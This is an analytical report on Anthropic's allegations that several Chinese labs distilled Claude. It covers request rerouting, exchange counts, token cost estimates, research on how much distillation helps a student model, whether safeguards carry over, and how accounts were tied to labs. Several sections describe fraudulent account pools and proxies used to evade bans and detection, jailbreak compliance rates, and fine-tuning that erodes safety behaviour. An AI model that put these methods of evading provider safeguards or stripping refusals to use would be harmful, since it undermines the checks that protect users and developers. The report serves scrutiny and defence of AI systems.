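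Customers could also have passed their own conversations to Claude in a way that would look much like rerouting. A programmer in China might use DeepSeek for easy tasks and switch to Claude, through a transfer station, for hard ones. Many coding tools resend the whole conversation after a switch, so Anthropic would receive DeepSeek's earlier answers from a fraudulent account.

The best evidence against this innocent explanation is Anthropic's statement that DeepSeek tagged users by the text in their requests. The tagging happened on DeepSeek's side, so Anthropic must have inferred it or seen a trace of it. Perhaps the tags were still attached when the requests arrived, or a DeepSeek engineer had asked Claude for help with the code. Either would be strong evidence that DeepSeek was involved, but Anthropic hasn't said what its statement is based on.

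### What a customer could have noticed

AI Productivity's *Kimi Identifies Itself as Claude When Asked What It Is* describes a shared conversation in which Kimi called itself Claude, and gives routing through Anthropic's API as one of two possible explanations. The response alone does not establish routing, because a model trained on Claude's text could also call itself Claude while running on Moonshot's own servers. The article notes that DeepSeek's R1 had sometimes called itself ChatGPT.

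The clue is even weaker for the DeepSeek customers, because Claude Code's standard instructions identify the model as Claude Code, and DeepSeek's own model might well repeat that.

A customer might also have noticed a sudden change in speed or style, or a frank answer to a political question that Kimi usually avoids. None of these signs is conclusive, since companies update their models without notice. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that outsiders can test a model whose weights are public, but need the service's own processing records to establish the source of an online answer. He advises business customers to ask suppliers which companies handle their requests and when the service switches models, and to remove working passwords from anything they upload for a trial.

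Anthropic could check for rerouting more directly by having someone type a long random string into Kimi and then searching its own logs for it. If the string turned up, Kimi's service must have passed it on somehow. The test might need many attempts, because Moonshot allegedly rerouted only some requests. A journalist could run it only with Anthropic's help. Anthropic's account doesn't mention such a test.

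No customer or routing service appears to have publicly confirmed the rerouting. The Reuters report *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026) presents it as Anthropic's allegation.

Anthropic is also less certain about what customers knew than parts of its report suggest. It first says that labs rerouted requests "without the knowledge or permission of those users", but later writes of Moonshot, "We do not know if Moonshot notified their customers". It says that DeepSeek relayed exchanges "without informing DeepSeek customers", then adds that the customers were "likely not made aware". A notice somewhere in the terms of service would not make the practice much more open, but it would affect whether the labs had broken their own rules.

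### The labs' answers and the Chinese investigation

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours, 林 reported. Xiaomi and SenseTime don't appear to have publicly answered these particular claims. Two weeks after the accusation, Xiaomi released the weights of its next model, MiMo-V2.6, under the permissive MIT license, according to Goodtech's *Xiaomi publie MiMo-V2.6 en open source sur fond de plagiat de Claude* (2026).

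China's commerce ministry called the US government's accusations of distillation groundless on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic published its report the next day, so the ministry's statement is not a denial that users' conversations were passed to Claude.

The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating both companies. This regulator licenses AI services, controls what data may leave the country, and can order a product off the market. It summoned all seven labs that Anthropic had named but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report, according to a reporter at The Information quoted in Stan's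 *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026). Officials visited both companies' offices and interviewed executives and staff to judge how serious the leak was, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a summary of press reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The officials reportedly feared that military, police and corporate data had reached the Americans.

An investigation doesn't confirm the claim, since a regulator would want to check such a leak even if it doubted Anthropic. When Stan wrote on 22 September, the regulator had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. Their silence is hard to interpret. A lab that had never forwarded a request could reassure its business customers with a short denial, but its lawyers might still advise it to say nothing during the investigation.

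The regulator can demand the labs' own records, which no American company or journalist can do. It also has little reason to help Anthropic, so a public finding that the data had left China would be unusually good evidence of rerouting. A finding that the data had stayed in China would be less informative, because Beijing might prefer to deal with an embarrassing leak privately.

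## How many exchanges were counted, and what the counts mean

Anthropic is the only accuser that has published totals by company. Google counted prompts in one campaign without saying who sent them, and OpenAI counted the July requests that fit one extraction pattern. The table combines figures from Anthropic's February post, its September report, and its June letter to two senators, which Reuters described in the report carried by Euronext. The last column shows each total divided by the number of days.

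| Published (2026) | Lab | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three February labs | – |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Included above | – |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Included above | – |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 640,000 |
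| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20,000 |

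The totals are a poor guide to how intense each campaign was. DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers two weeks instead of three months, so DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast. Anthropic gave no total for MiniMax after February and none at all for SenseTime, whose alleged purchases of transcripts would not appear in a count of exchanges.

### The June letter about Alibaba

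In its letter of 10 June, Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date", according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the campaign was larger than the three February campaigns combined, and that Anthropic had never before accused one of China's big technology conglomerates. Anthropic told the senators and White House officials that the operators had targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning. It asked for penalties against companies that practice distillation, and for clearer antitrust guidelines so that American labs could share more information about it. Alibaba had no comment.

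Anthropic also said that the campaign took place after the White House's April memo on distillation, in defiance of the administration's warnings. But the counted period begins on 22 April, and the memo went out on 23 April. Most of the traffic probably came later, but whoever started the campaign wasn't reacting to the memo.

The letter linked distillation to China's chances of matching Mythos Preview, which Anthropic does not offer to the general public. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. The argument must therefore be that training on weaker Claude models would help Alibaba catch up in general, which is much harder to measure than the number of requests.

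### From totals to rates

The letter gives a total, exact dates and a number of accounts, so it allows the fullest calculation. From 22 April to 5 June is 45 days, inclusive. Dividing 28.8 million exchanges by 45 gives 640,000 a day, or about seven a second. Spread over 25,000 accounts, that is about 26 per account per day, the rate given earlier. The figure of 860 per account at Alibaba's peak comes from dividing nearly 3 million exchanges in one day by about 3,500 accounts.

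An Anthropic study of Claude Code found that people use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, which gives a rough idea of normal use. An account that sent 860 requests a day, seven days a week, but was active for only 20 hours of that week would send one every 12 seconds while active. A coding agent can work that fast during a task, but few people keep one that busy every hour they use it. At 26 requests a day, the same account would send about nine an hour, which is light use for a coding agent.

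The peak rate therefore suggests that software was feeding the accounts continuously, or that several people shared each one. The June rate is a poor guide to any single account's activity and is probably too low, because the figure of 25,000 seems to cover every account the operators used in those six weeks, including any that Anthropic had already banned. If only 3,500 were open on a typical day, as at the later peak, each would have handled about 180 exchanges a day, seven times the simple average, and lasted about six days. Anthropic could replace this guess with a real figure by publishing the number of accounts active each day.

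None of these rates proves that a lab was collecting training data. Ten thousand programmers each sending 300 requests a day through a coding agent could have produced the peak of 3 million, and a company of Alibaba's size could plausibly have that many who wanted to use Claude. At the same rate, about 70 programmers could have produced Xiaomi's 20,000 a day. The fixed instruction that Anthropic reports finding in Alibaba's requests is better evidence that a lab was collecting training data.

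Daily and hourly counts would help distinguish the two explanations, but Anthropic hasn't published them. Programmers send fewer requests at night, and many would have been away during China's May Day holiday, which falls within the period covered by the June letter. A program that collects answers can keep running overnight and through the holiday.

### What one exchange can contain

Anthropic doesn't define an exchange in either report, but in September it gave Xiaomi's total once as "requests" and once as "exchanges". So a request to grade one sentence presumably counts as much as one containing hours of programming. CGTN (2026), China's state-run international broadcaster, reported that coding agents can use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

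The difference comes mostly from repetition. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 50 steps, and its first request contains 5,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step, Claude replies with 500 tokens, a tool returns another 500, and the agent's software sends the whole conversation back for the next step. By the end, Claude has processed 1,475,000 input tokens and generated 25,000, but the full transcript is only about 55,000 tokens long. Anthropic would count 50 exchanges, but a lab might store them as a single training example.

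Real traffic can look much like the bug-fixing example. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates usage on the router OpenRouter. For one DeepSeek model offered through Alibaba, input made up 98.6 percent of the tokens, and 94.9 percent of that input came from a cache, a store of text the service had recently processed. The corresponding figures in the bug-fixing example would be about 98 and 96 percent.

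Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could be 151 million separate questions, about 3 million tasks of 50 steps each, or a mixture. Anthropic said the campaign targeted long tasks, so the number of separate tasks was probably well below 151 million.

The total may also include requests that were useless to the collector. A program that gets no reply within a minute often resends the request, a collector may ask a question eight times and keep only the best answer, and Claude refuses some requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it removed duplicates, server errors or refusals before counting. Zhipu's total also includes its many cleaning requests, which added little new material.

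A small number of exchanges can also contain a lot of text. Xiaomi has the lowest total in the September report, but it allegedly sent Claude users' stored sessions, some of which may have been very long. If each request contained 50,000 tokens, Xiaomi's 400,000 requests would come to 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's February total is more than a third of Xiaomi's, but at 3,000 tokens per exchange it would come to less than half a billion tokens.

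### Tokens and cost

Estimating the number of tokens in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, and their cost, requires a guess about how long the exchanges were. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the models that Alibaba allegedly targeted, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The table covers three possible kinds of exchange, and each row assumes that all 151 million were of that kind.

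| Assumed exchange | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total tokens | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, with reasoning written out | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.45 trillion | $8 million |
| Hard question, with long reasoning | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1.8 trillion | $39 million |
| Average step in the 50-step task | 29,500 | 500 | 4.5 trillion | $24 million, or $5 million with caching |

In the first row, each exchange costs 5.5 cents, half a cent for the question and five cents for the answer, or about $8.3 million for all of them. In the third row, the 50-step task costs $8.00 at the ordinary rates. Caching lowers this to $1.67 because Anthropic charges only $0.50 per million tokens to reuse stored text, though storing it for five minutes costs $6.25 per million. An agentic campaign could therefore use ten times as many tokens as a campaign of short questions and still cost less.

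In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert made a similar estimate for the February campaigns. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he got 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The same assumption gives 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens for Alibaba's summer total, within the range in the table. According to 许, Anthropic refused to sell trillions of tokens to distillers, a figure of the same order of magnitude. This is only a loose check, because that figure covers all distillers and counts traffic that Anthropic turned away.

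Even token counts are not fully comparable across models. Opus 4.7 splits the same text into about 30 percent more tokens than Opus 4.6, so an identical conversation costs more on the newer model. The operators may also have paid less than list prices if they used stolen cards or shared subscriptions, or more if a reseller added a margin.

The range is still useful for judging larger claims. According to The Next Web, US officials have estimated that unauthorized distillation costs American labs billions of dollars. At list prices, the largest campaign Anthropic has reported would have cost perhaps $5 million to $40 million. If the officials are right, nearly all of the loss must come from competition with the resulting models rather than unpaid use. That loss is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how many customers would have bought an American model if the Chinese one had been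 worse.

Anthropic could narrow the range. In October it reported that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It must therefore have had some estimate of that number, but it has published only the ratio. A token total for each lab, with input and output separated, would be much more informative than the number of exchanges.

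### Whether the campaigns grew

Alibaba's reported total rose from 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter to 151 million in September. The two periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June. If Anthropic missed nothing in its June count, the September total includes at most 28.8 million exchanges from before 6 June, so at least 122 million must have come in the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate in the letter.

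The campaign would also be unusually steady, with an eight-week average nearly three-quarters of its peak. That is possible, since Alibaba allegedly had a second pool of accounts to use after a ban. Alternatively, Anthropic may have rechecked its logs after writing the letter and found traffic from May that it had missed. Anthropic says it strengthened its detection earlier in the year, alongside the launch of Fable 5, and an investigator who discovers one new account in a pool can often find many others. Both explanations may be partly right, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

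The number of accounts falls from almost 25,000 to about 3,500 as the number of exchanges rises, but this doesn't show that Alibaba switched to using fewer accounts. The first figure appears to count all the accounts used over six weeks, and the second those active at the daily peak. The nearly 5,000 accounts that Anthropic mentions elsewhere belonged to a single pool, so all three figures can be correct.

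DeepSeek's count rose more sharply. Its 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July are about 80 times its February total. DeepSeek may have expanded a small experiment into a major operation. Lambert thought the February traffic was probably the work of a small team that much of the company didn't know about. But by July DeepSeek was allegedly also relaying its customers' requests to Claude, which could add many exchanges with little work by its staff.

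The figures for Moonshot allow a rough estimate of the relayed share. Moonshot allegedly relayed about 30,000 customer requests a day for ten days, while the whole campaign averaged 250,000 exchanges a day. If Moonshot had relayed requests at the ten-day rate from May to July, they would make up about an eighth of the campaign's total. But Anthropic describes the ten days as "one instance", so Moonshot may have relayed more at other times.

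Extrapolating from short periods is risky. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have sent about 80 million exchanges in three months, far more than Moonshot. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the 14 days were the whole campaign, the busiest part of it, or just the part it examined. Zhipu's rate, for example, may have varied widely within its 17-day period. Over 3 million of its 3.4 million exchanges came in ten days of June. If those ten days fall within that period, Zhipu's rate in the other seven was only about a fifth as high.

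Anthropic labels its September totals as the scale of "distillation attacks", which suggests that it tried to leave out other use, but it doesn't explain how. Alibaba allegedly used Claude for engineering too, and some accounts in its pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An engineer's request to improve a training program and a collector's request for an example of one could be identical. Any sorting of that traffic must have involved judgment, and Anthropic could have assigned some requests to the wrong purpose or the wrong lab.

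The totals could also be too low, because they include only the requests to Claude that Anthropic detected. Lambert noted in February that it was hard to know how much the labs had used Claude undetected or used other American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the figures do not measure how widespread distillation is in China. A lab that Anthropic has never named may be better at avoiding detection, or it may not distill Claude at all.

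### The missing total

Anthropic has not published its total number of exchanges for any of these periods, so nobody outside the company can say what share of Claude's traffic came from the alleged campaigns. Revenue allows a very rough comparison. The Deep View (2026) put Anthropic's mid-2026 revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion, or almost $12 billion for three months. Even the highest cost estimate for Alibaba's exchanges, $39 million, is about 0.3 percent of the three-month figure. The share of traffic could be higher or lower, because Anthropic also earns money from subscriptions, which don't charge by the token.

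Without the total number of exchanges Claude handled, the risk of error is also harder to judge. Even a low error rate can greatly distort the count if the exchanges being counted are a small share of that total. Suppose Claude handled 50 billion exchanges from May to July, a number invented for illustration. If Anthropic had wrongly attributed one in a thousand of them to Alibaba, that would be 50 million errors, a third of the reported count.

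Anthropic attributes accounts to labs in groups, so its mistakes would probably be spread less evenly. Even if most groups are right, one wrong group could add millions of exchanges to a lab's total. At the reported peak, a pool of 3,500 accounts would have added 3 million in a single day.

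## How much harvested outputs can improve another model

In February Anthropic attributed the Chinese labs' rapid progress in significant part to capabilities extracted from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and call distillation the core of those labs' AI development. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower".

Whether these claims are right depends on how much a student model learns from a given amount of a teacher model's text, and on how good the student would have become without it. The number of exchanges isn't enough to tell. Researchers have often measured how much students learn, but mostly with students far smaller than the accused labs' main models.

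### Open experiments with known sample sizes

A thousand examples can improve a model substantially. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, gathered about 59,000 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each. They picked 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and fine-tuned an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on them. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions, the model's score rose from 8 correct answers (26.7 percent) to 15 (50.0 percent). Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16 correct answers, and training on a random 1,000 gave 11.

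DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on roughly 800,000 worked solutions from R1, and it scored 72.6 percent on the same exam. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller student on 1.2 million examples, and it beat DeepSeek's distilled model of that size by about 15 points on the 2025 exam. They also found that QwQ-32B, an open Qwen model, was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on several of the tests.

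*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) is the open experiment closest to the alleged campaigns. It recorded about 5,000 sessions in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed bugs in copies of real software projects, and trained a Qwen coding model on the recordings.

| Study (2025) | Teacher | Student | Examples | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Gemini Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 50.0% on AIME 2024 |
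| DeepSeek | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | About 800,000 | 72.6% on AIME 2024 |
| OpenThoughts | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2 million | 53% on AIME 2025 |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | About 5,000 sessions | 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified |

Qwen had presumably learned the mathematics in its original training, since a thousand examples can't have taught it much. The traces taught it to work at length and check its work before answering. Imitation helps a student model much less if it lacks the underlying knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data. The students learned ChatGPT's style, and crowd workers rated their outputs as competitive with ChatGPT's. On more targeted tests, however, the students closed little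 or none of the gap with ChatGPT in tasks that the data didn't cover well.

The Qwen students in the table also had a lot of room to improve, because they had little or no prior training in long reasoning. In 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba start from models that already reason well. The same thousand examples would improve those models far less, so the open experiments probably overstate how much each harvested answer helps a leading lab.

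### The developers' own tests

OpenAI published an experiment in November 2026 to explain why it protects exact reasoning traces. According to 新智元, OpenAI trained two student models from the same base model on programming and defensive security material. One learned from exact traces, including some from a teacher at the level of GPT-6 Astra, and the other learned from the summaries and final answers that ordinary users can see. After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces generally scored much higher on cybersecurity benchmarks.

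OpenAI then gave both students light RL and tested them again with different inference budgets, which limit how much computation a model can spend on a problem. The student trained on traces still led at the largest budget, but the one trained on summaries did slightly better at smaller ones. O'Shei mentions only the trace-trained student's lead. The reversal makes sense if exact traces teach a student to explore, make mistakes and recover, since that takes a lot of text and helps only when the budget is large enough for the student to finish.

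Both students in this experiment learned from the teacher, so the gap between them measures what a collector gains by getting past the summaries. That gap could be small even if distillation helped both students a great deal. The same is true of Anthropic's comparison of full and summarized traces on SWE-bench Verified. Measuring the effect of distillation itself would also require the same student's score after the same amount of training on other data.

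In its September report, Anthropic said its own research on distillation had found "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding, data analysis and reasoning, from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested. It didn't identify the student model or give the number of exchanges or a score. "Fewer" is also vague, because the campaigns in the report range from 400,000 exchanges to 151 million. After s1 and SWE-smith, it would be surprising if Anthropic had found no uplift. The importance of the finding depends on whether the student model was already good, which Anthropic didn't disclose.

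Anthropic also reported that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its experiment. Agreement between two competitors is some evidence that reasoning carries over between subjects, but both made the claim while arguing for protecting their reasoning traces.

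### What reinforcement learning adds

These comparisons matter less if a lab keeps training its student model after distillation, as any leading lab would. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared small models trained on mathematics by distillation, by reinforcement learning (RL), or by distillation followed by RL. RL alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and the combination beat either method alone.

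Their explanation is that distillation makes more problems solvable within many attempts, and RL then makes the successful attempts more reliable. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. If RL gives it 16 attempts, it has only a 1.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so there is almost never a success to reward. If distillation raises its success rate to 2 percent per attempt, that chance rises to 28 percent. The student still fails most attempts, but it now succeeds often enough for RL to make progress.

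Javaheri and colleagues also trained one small student model on data rebuilt from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another on data rebuilt from those of GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, these students performed about as well as ones trained on the full hidden reasoning traces. If that also holds for large models, a defense that cuts extracted reasoning by 90 to 99 percent could reduce the benefit to a distiller by much less than 90 percent.

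This result may not hold more broadly. The students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters, the tasks were all mathematical, and OpenAI's experiment still found an advantage for exact traces at the largest budget. A long hacking task could well depend on details that a summary leaves out. But the developers have mostly tested defenses only right after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues list the evaluation in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as one example.

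They found something similar when the teacher's answers were deliberately made less useful for training, a defense close to what the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. Mild versions, which lowered the teacher's own performance by 10 or 30 percent, set the student back at first, but RL removed almost all of the disadvantage. The only version that did lasting damage to the student lowered the teacher's performance by 86 percent, more than any paying customer would accept.

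### What 150,000 or 13 million exchanges could do

Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February that he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next major model, V4. That is probably right for the model as a whole. But if every exchange had produced one good worked solution, DeepSeek would have had 150 times as many as s1 used, and nearly a fifth as many as it had used for its own distilled models. That could be enough to improve one narrow skill. Lambert also says that distillation can bring "massive performance boosts" where a lab has no full training pipeline of its own.

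The exchanges would have provided fewer training examples if each was one step in an agentic session. At 50 steps per session, 150,000 exchanges make 3,000 sessions, fewer than SWE-smith used. DeepSeek also used some of its requests to get grades and political rewrites, which would not have taught a model to reason.

If each session took 50 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would make 260,000 sessions, about fifty times as many as in SWE-smith. Even after discarding 90% of them, MiniMax would have had five times as many. SWE-smith's result came from a 32-billion-parameter student model, and a larger model that was already a decent coding agent would have gained less from each session. Even so, MiniMax would have had enough material to make a difference in post-training.

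Lambert reached a similar conclusion by estimating token counts. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together harvested 150 to 400 billion tokens, while the SFT dataset for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had 20 billion. He thought increasing such a dataset tenfold would be very reasonable, so the harvested outputs could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

That estimate may be much too high for agentic work, where most of the tokens are repeats. In the earlier example of a 50-step bug fix, each exchange adds only about 1,100 new tokens on average. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contain about 14 billion new tokens. This is still a serious amount of training data, but Olmo 3, an open project with far less money than MiniMax, assembled somewhat more.

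Training on more exchanges doesn't reliably produce a better student model. In s1, using 59 times as much data led to only one more correct exam answer, and the choice of examples mattered more than their number. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly make the student worse. Some exchanges, such as Zhipu's cleaning requests, also add few new examples.

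A lab's reported total is therefore a poor guide to how capable its models are. Zhipu's is about 2 percent of Alibaba's, yet Zhipu says GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym. Zhipu may have chosen its requests better, or distillation may have had little to do with the result, and the totals are compatible with either explanation.

### The case for a smaller role

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by someone at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills other models, argues that outsiders greatly exaggerate how much Chinese labs owe to American ones. Labs use distilled data mostly as a "cold start", which makes a model good enough for reinforcement learning to work. The big improvements come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace these attempts, because the model being trained has to learn from what it actually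 does.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that the cold start is optional. It trained R1-Zero from a base model by RL alone, without any worked solutions to imitate, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from about 16 percent to more than 70. The base model had been trained on a great deal of text from the internet, which by then included text written by ChatGPT. According to the essay, training this way was less efficient and the result was "slightly wonky".

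In the same DeepSeek research, however, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6 percent on the exam after imitating R1 and only 47.0 percent after RL alone. Javaheri and colleagues found RL more effective, but their main teacher had only 14 billion parameters, so there was less to gain from imitating it. A very strong teacher seems to help a weak student most. Alibaba's small Qwen models may therefore gain more from Claude than the largest models of any of these labs.

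RL also needs a lot of computing power, most of which goes to generating the student's own attempts, according to Lambert. The Frontier Model Forum also says that a student's abilities depend partly on the compute available to train it. Collecting more answers doesn't remove this need, but it can save a lab some of the chips it would otherwise use to produce synthetic data. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute. Chinese labs have more reason than most to use it because they have trouble buying chips.

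The essay's argument is weakest on what holds RL back. It says the usual obstacles are a shortage of varied, robust practice environments and unreliable checking of answers, and that each lab has to solve these problems itself. But Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi, Alibaba and Zhipu used Claude for this work. If so, American models may have contributed more by doing this engineering than by supplying answers for student models to imitate, and experiments on imitation would not measure that contribution.

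Labs also have alternatives to Claude's answers. American developers pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning, and according to the essay, there is no reason Chinese labs couldn't hire them too. The Chinese labs distill because it is cheaper and easier. Kevin Xu of Interconnected is less optimistic about their supply of data and calls it a myth that China has a data advantage in developing frontier models. He visited most of the leading Chinese labs, including the three that Anthropic accused in February.

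A lab can even use its own model as the teacher. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) of CTGT trained models to reason about finance. A model trained on its own outputs scored as well as one trained on those of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a stronger model. Finance is a narrow subject, and self-training presumably works less well on problems the model almost never solves.

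Lambert's *The Distillation Panic* (May 2026) objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it groups a standard training technique with abuses such as jailbreaking and false identities. Grouping them also confuses estimates of how much harvested outputs help. Chinese labs also train on outputs from one another's models and their own, so heavy use of synthetic data doesn't show that they rely heavily on Claude.

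Whether the labs "depend" on American models is partly a matter of definition. R1-Zero is strong evidence that they could build good models without American ones, but the experiments make it quite likely that those models would arrive later or cost more. None of the experiments shows how much later. Lambert doubts that the contribution is crucial, or that anyone could easily measure it in months.

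### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic's wording on safeguards has changed. In February it wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" them, and in September it said that safeguards "do not transfer". In October it described the labs' conduct rather than the effect of distillation, saying that labs had "in practice" released such models without proportionally robust safeguards.

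Training a model on Claude's text can't reproduce the safeguards that run on Anthropic's side, such as the classifiers that screen requests, the identity checks and the bans. But if a model's weights are public, anyone can run it without a classifier or train it further until it stops refusing, whether or not it learned from Claude.

A student model can imitate the refusals another model has learned to give, because they appear in that model's outputs, but whether it does depends on what the collector keeps. Someone who wants coding data will discard refusals as failed requests, and ordinary coding tasks produce few of them anyway.

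CTGT's study tests Anthropic's claim with the nationalities reversed, using a Chinese teacher and American students. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was 45 points more censored on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions. Students that learned finance from it got better at finance but stayed as uncensored as the American model they started from. The result fits Anthropic's claim, since the teacher's censorship didn't carry over through training data about finance. But Yu and colleagues tested political censorship, and refusals to help with weapons might behave differently. CTGT also markets AI to financial firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a Chinese teacher is safe to use.

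A lab that wanted Claude's refusals could collect them, for example by having Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about weapons. DeepSeek allegedly did this with political questions.

Training on a teacher's answers can also weaken a student's existing safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started with a Llama 2 chat model that gave harmful answers to 0.3 percent of harmful requests. After they fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, the rate rose to 16.1 percent, even though they had not tried to make the model harmful. A lab can repair such damage if it does further safety training.

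Existing measurements suggest that several of the accused labs' models have weak safeguards. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards.

These figures support Anthropic's October wording well, but they don't show that distillation caused the weakness. DeepSeek might have done just as little safety training if it had never seen an American model's output. To separate the effect of distillation from the effect of limited safety training, someone would have to train the same student model with and without Claude's answers, give both versions the same safety training, and compare how often they refuse.

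## How campaigns were tied to named companies

Anthropic's totals for each lab are accurate only if it identified the labs correctly. Fraudulent accounts use false names, so Anthropic has to infer from technical traces who sent the requests, a process investigators call attribution.

To show that Moonshot distilled Claude, for example, Anthropic must establish that a group of accounts acted together, that one organization directed them, that this organization was Moonshot, and that it wanted the answers for training. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Fifty accounts that start and stop together may belong to a reseller with many customers. A lab may direct its own accounts but use them only to write software.

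Small doubts about each step add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic is 90 percent sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones are right. The chance that all four are right is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

Some evidence supports several steps at once, which improves the odds. In February Anthropic said it had compared IP addresses, the metadata of requests and the infrastructure behind them, and that other companies in the industry had backed up some of its findings. Anthropic's September report has no such list. The clues to each lab's identity that Anthropic has described are these:

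| Lab | Clues to its identity |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Request metadata; infrastructure; timing that matched its product roadmap |
| Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime | None specified |

Alibaba's campaign is by far the largest that Anthropic has reported, yet Anthropic has not explained how it identified the company.

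### Linking accounts to one another

Every request comes from an IP address, the number that tells the network where to send the reply. Investigators correlate addresses by looking for accounts that share one, or for an address that also appears in a company's known activity. If forty accounts under different names all connect from one small server, somebody is probably running them together. An address registered to a lab's office would be much better evidence because it would also point to the lab.

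A lab that goes through a proxy service normally leaves neither trace, because Anthropic sees only the proxy's address. Shared addresses can also mislead, since mobile networks and universities often put thousands of unrelated people behind a few of them. IP correlation works best when someone makes a mistake, such as connecting once without the proxy. According to Anthropic, the hacker who searched 1.8 million apps for credentials made such a mistake and exposed the address of one of their own servers.

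A correct match can still lead to the wrong kind of organization. For example, Anthropic traced the operator of the reseller's account behind the virus-research grant application to proxies that a banned account farm also used. An investigator who looked only at the proxy addresses might have mistaken the reseller's unrelated customers for one group.

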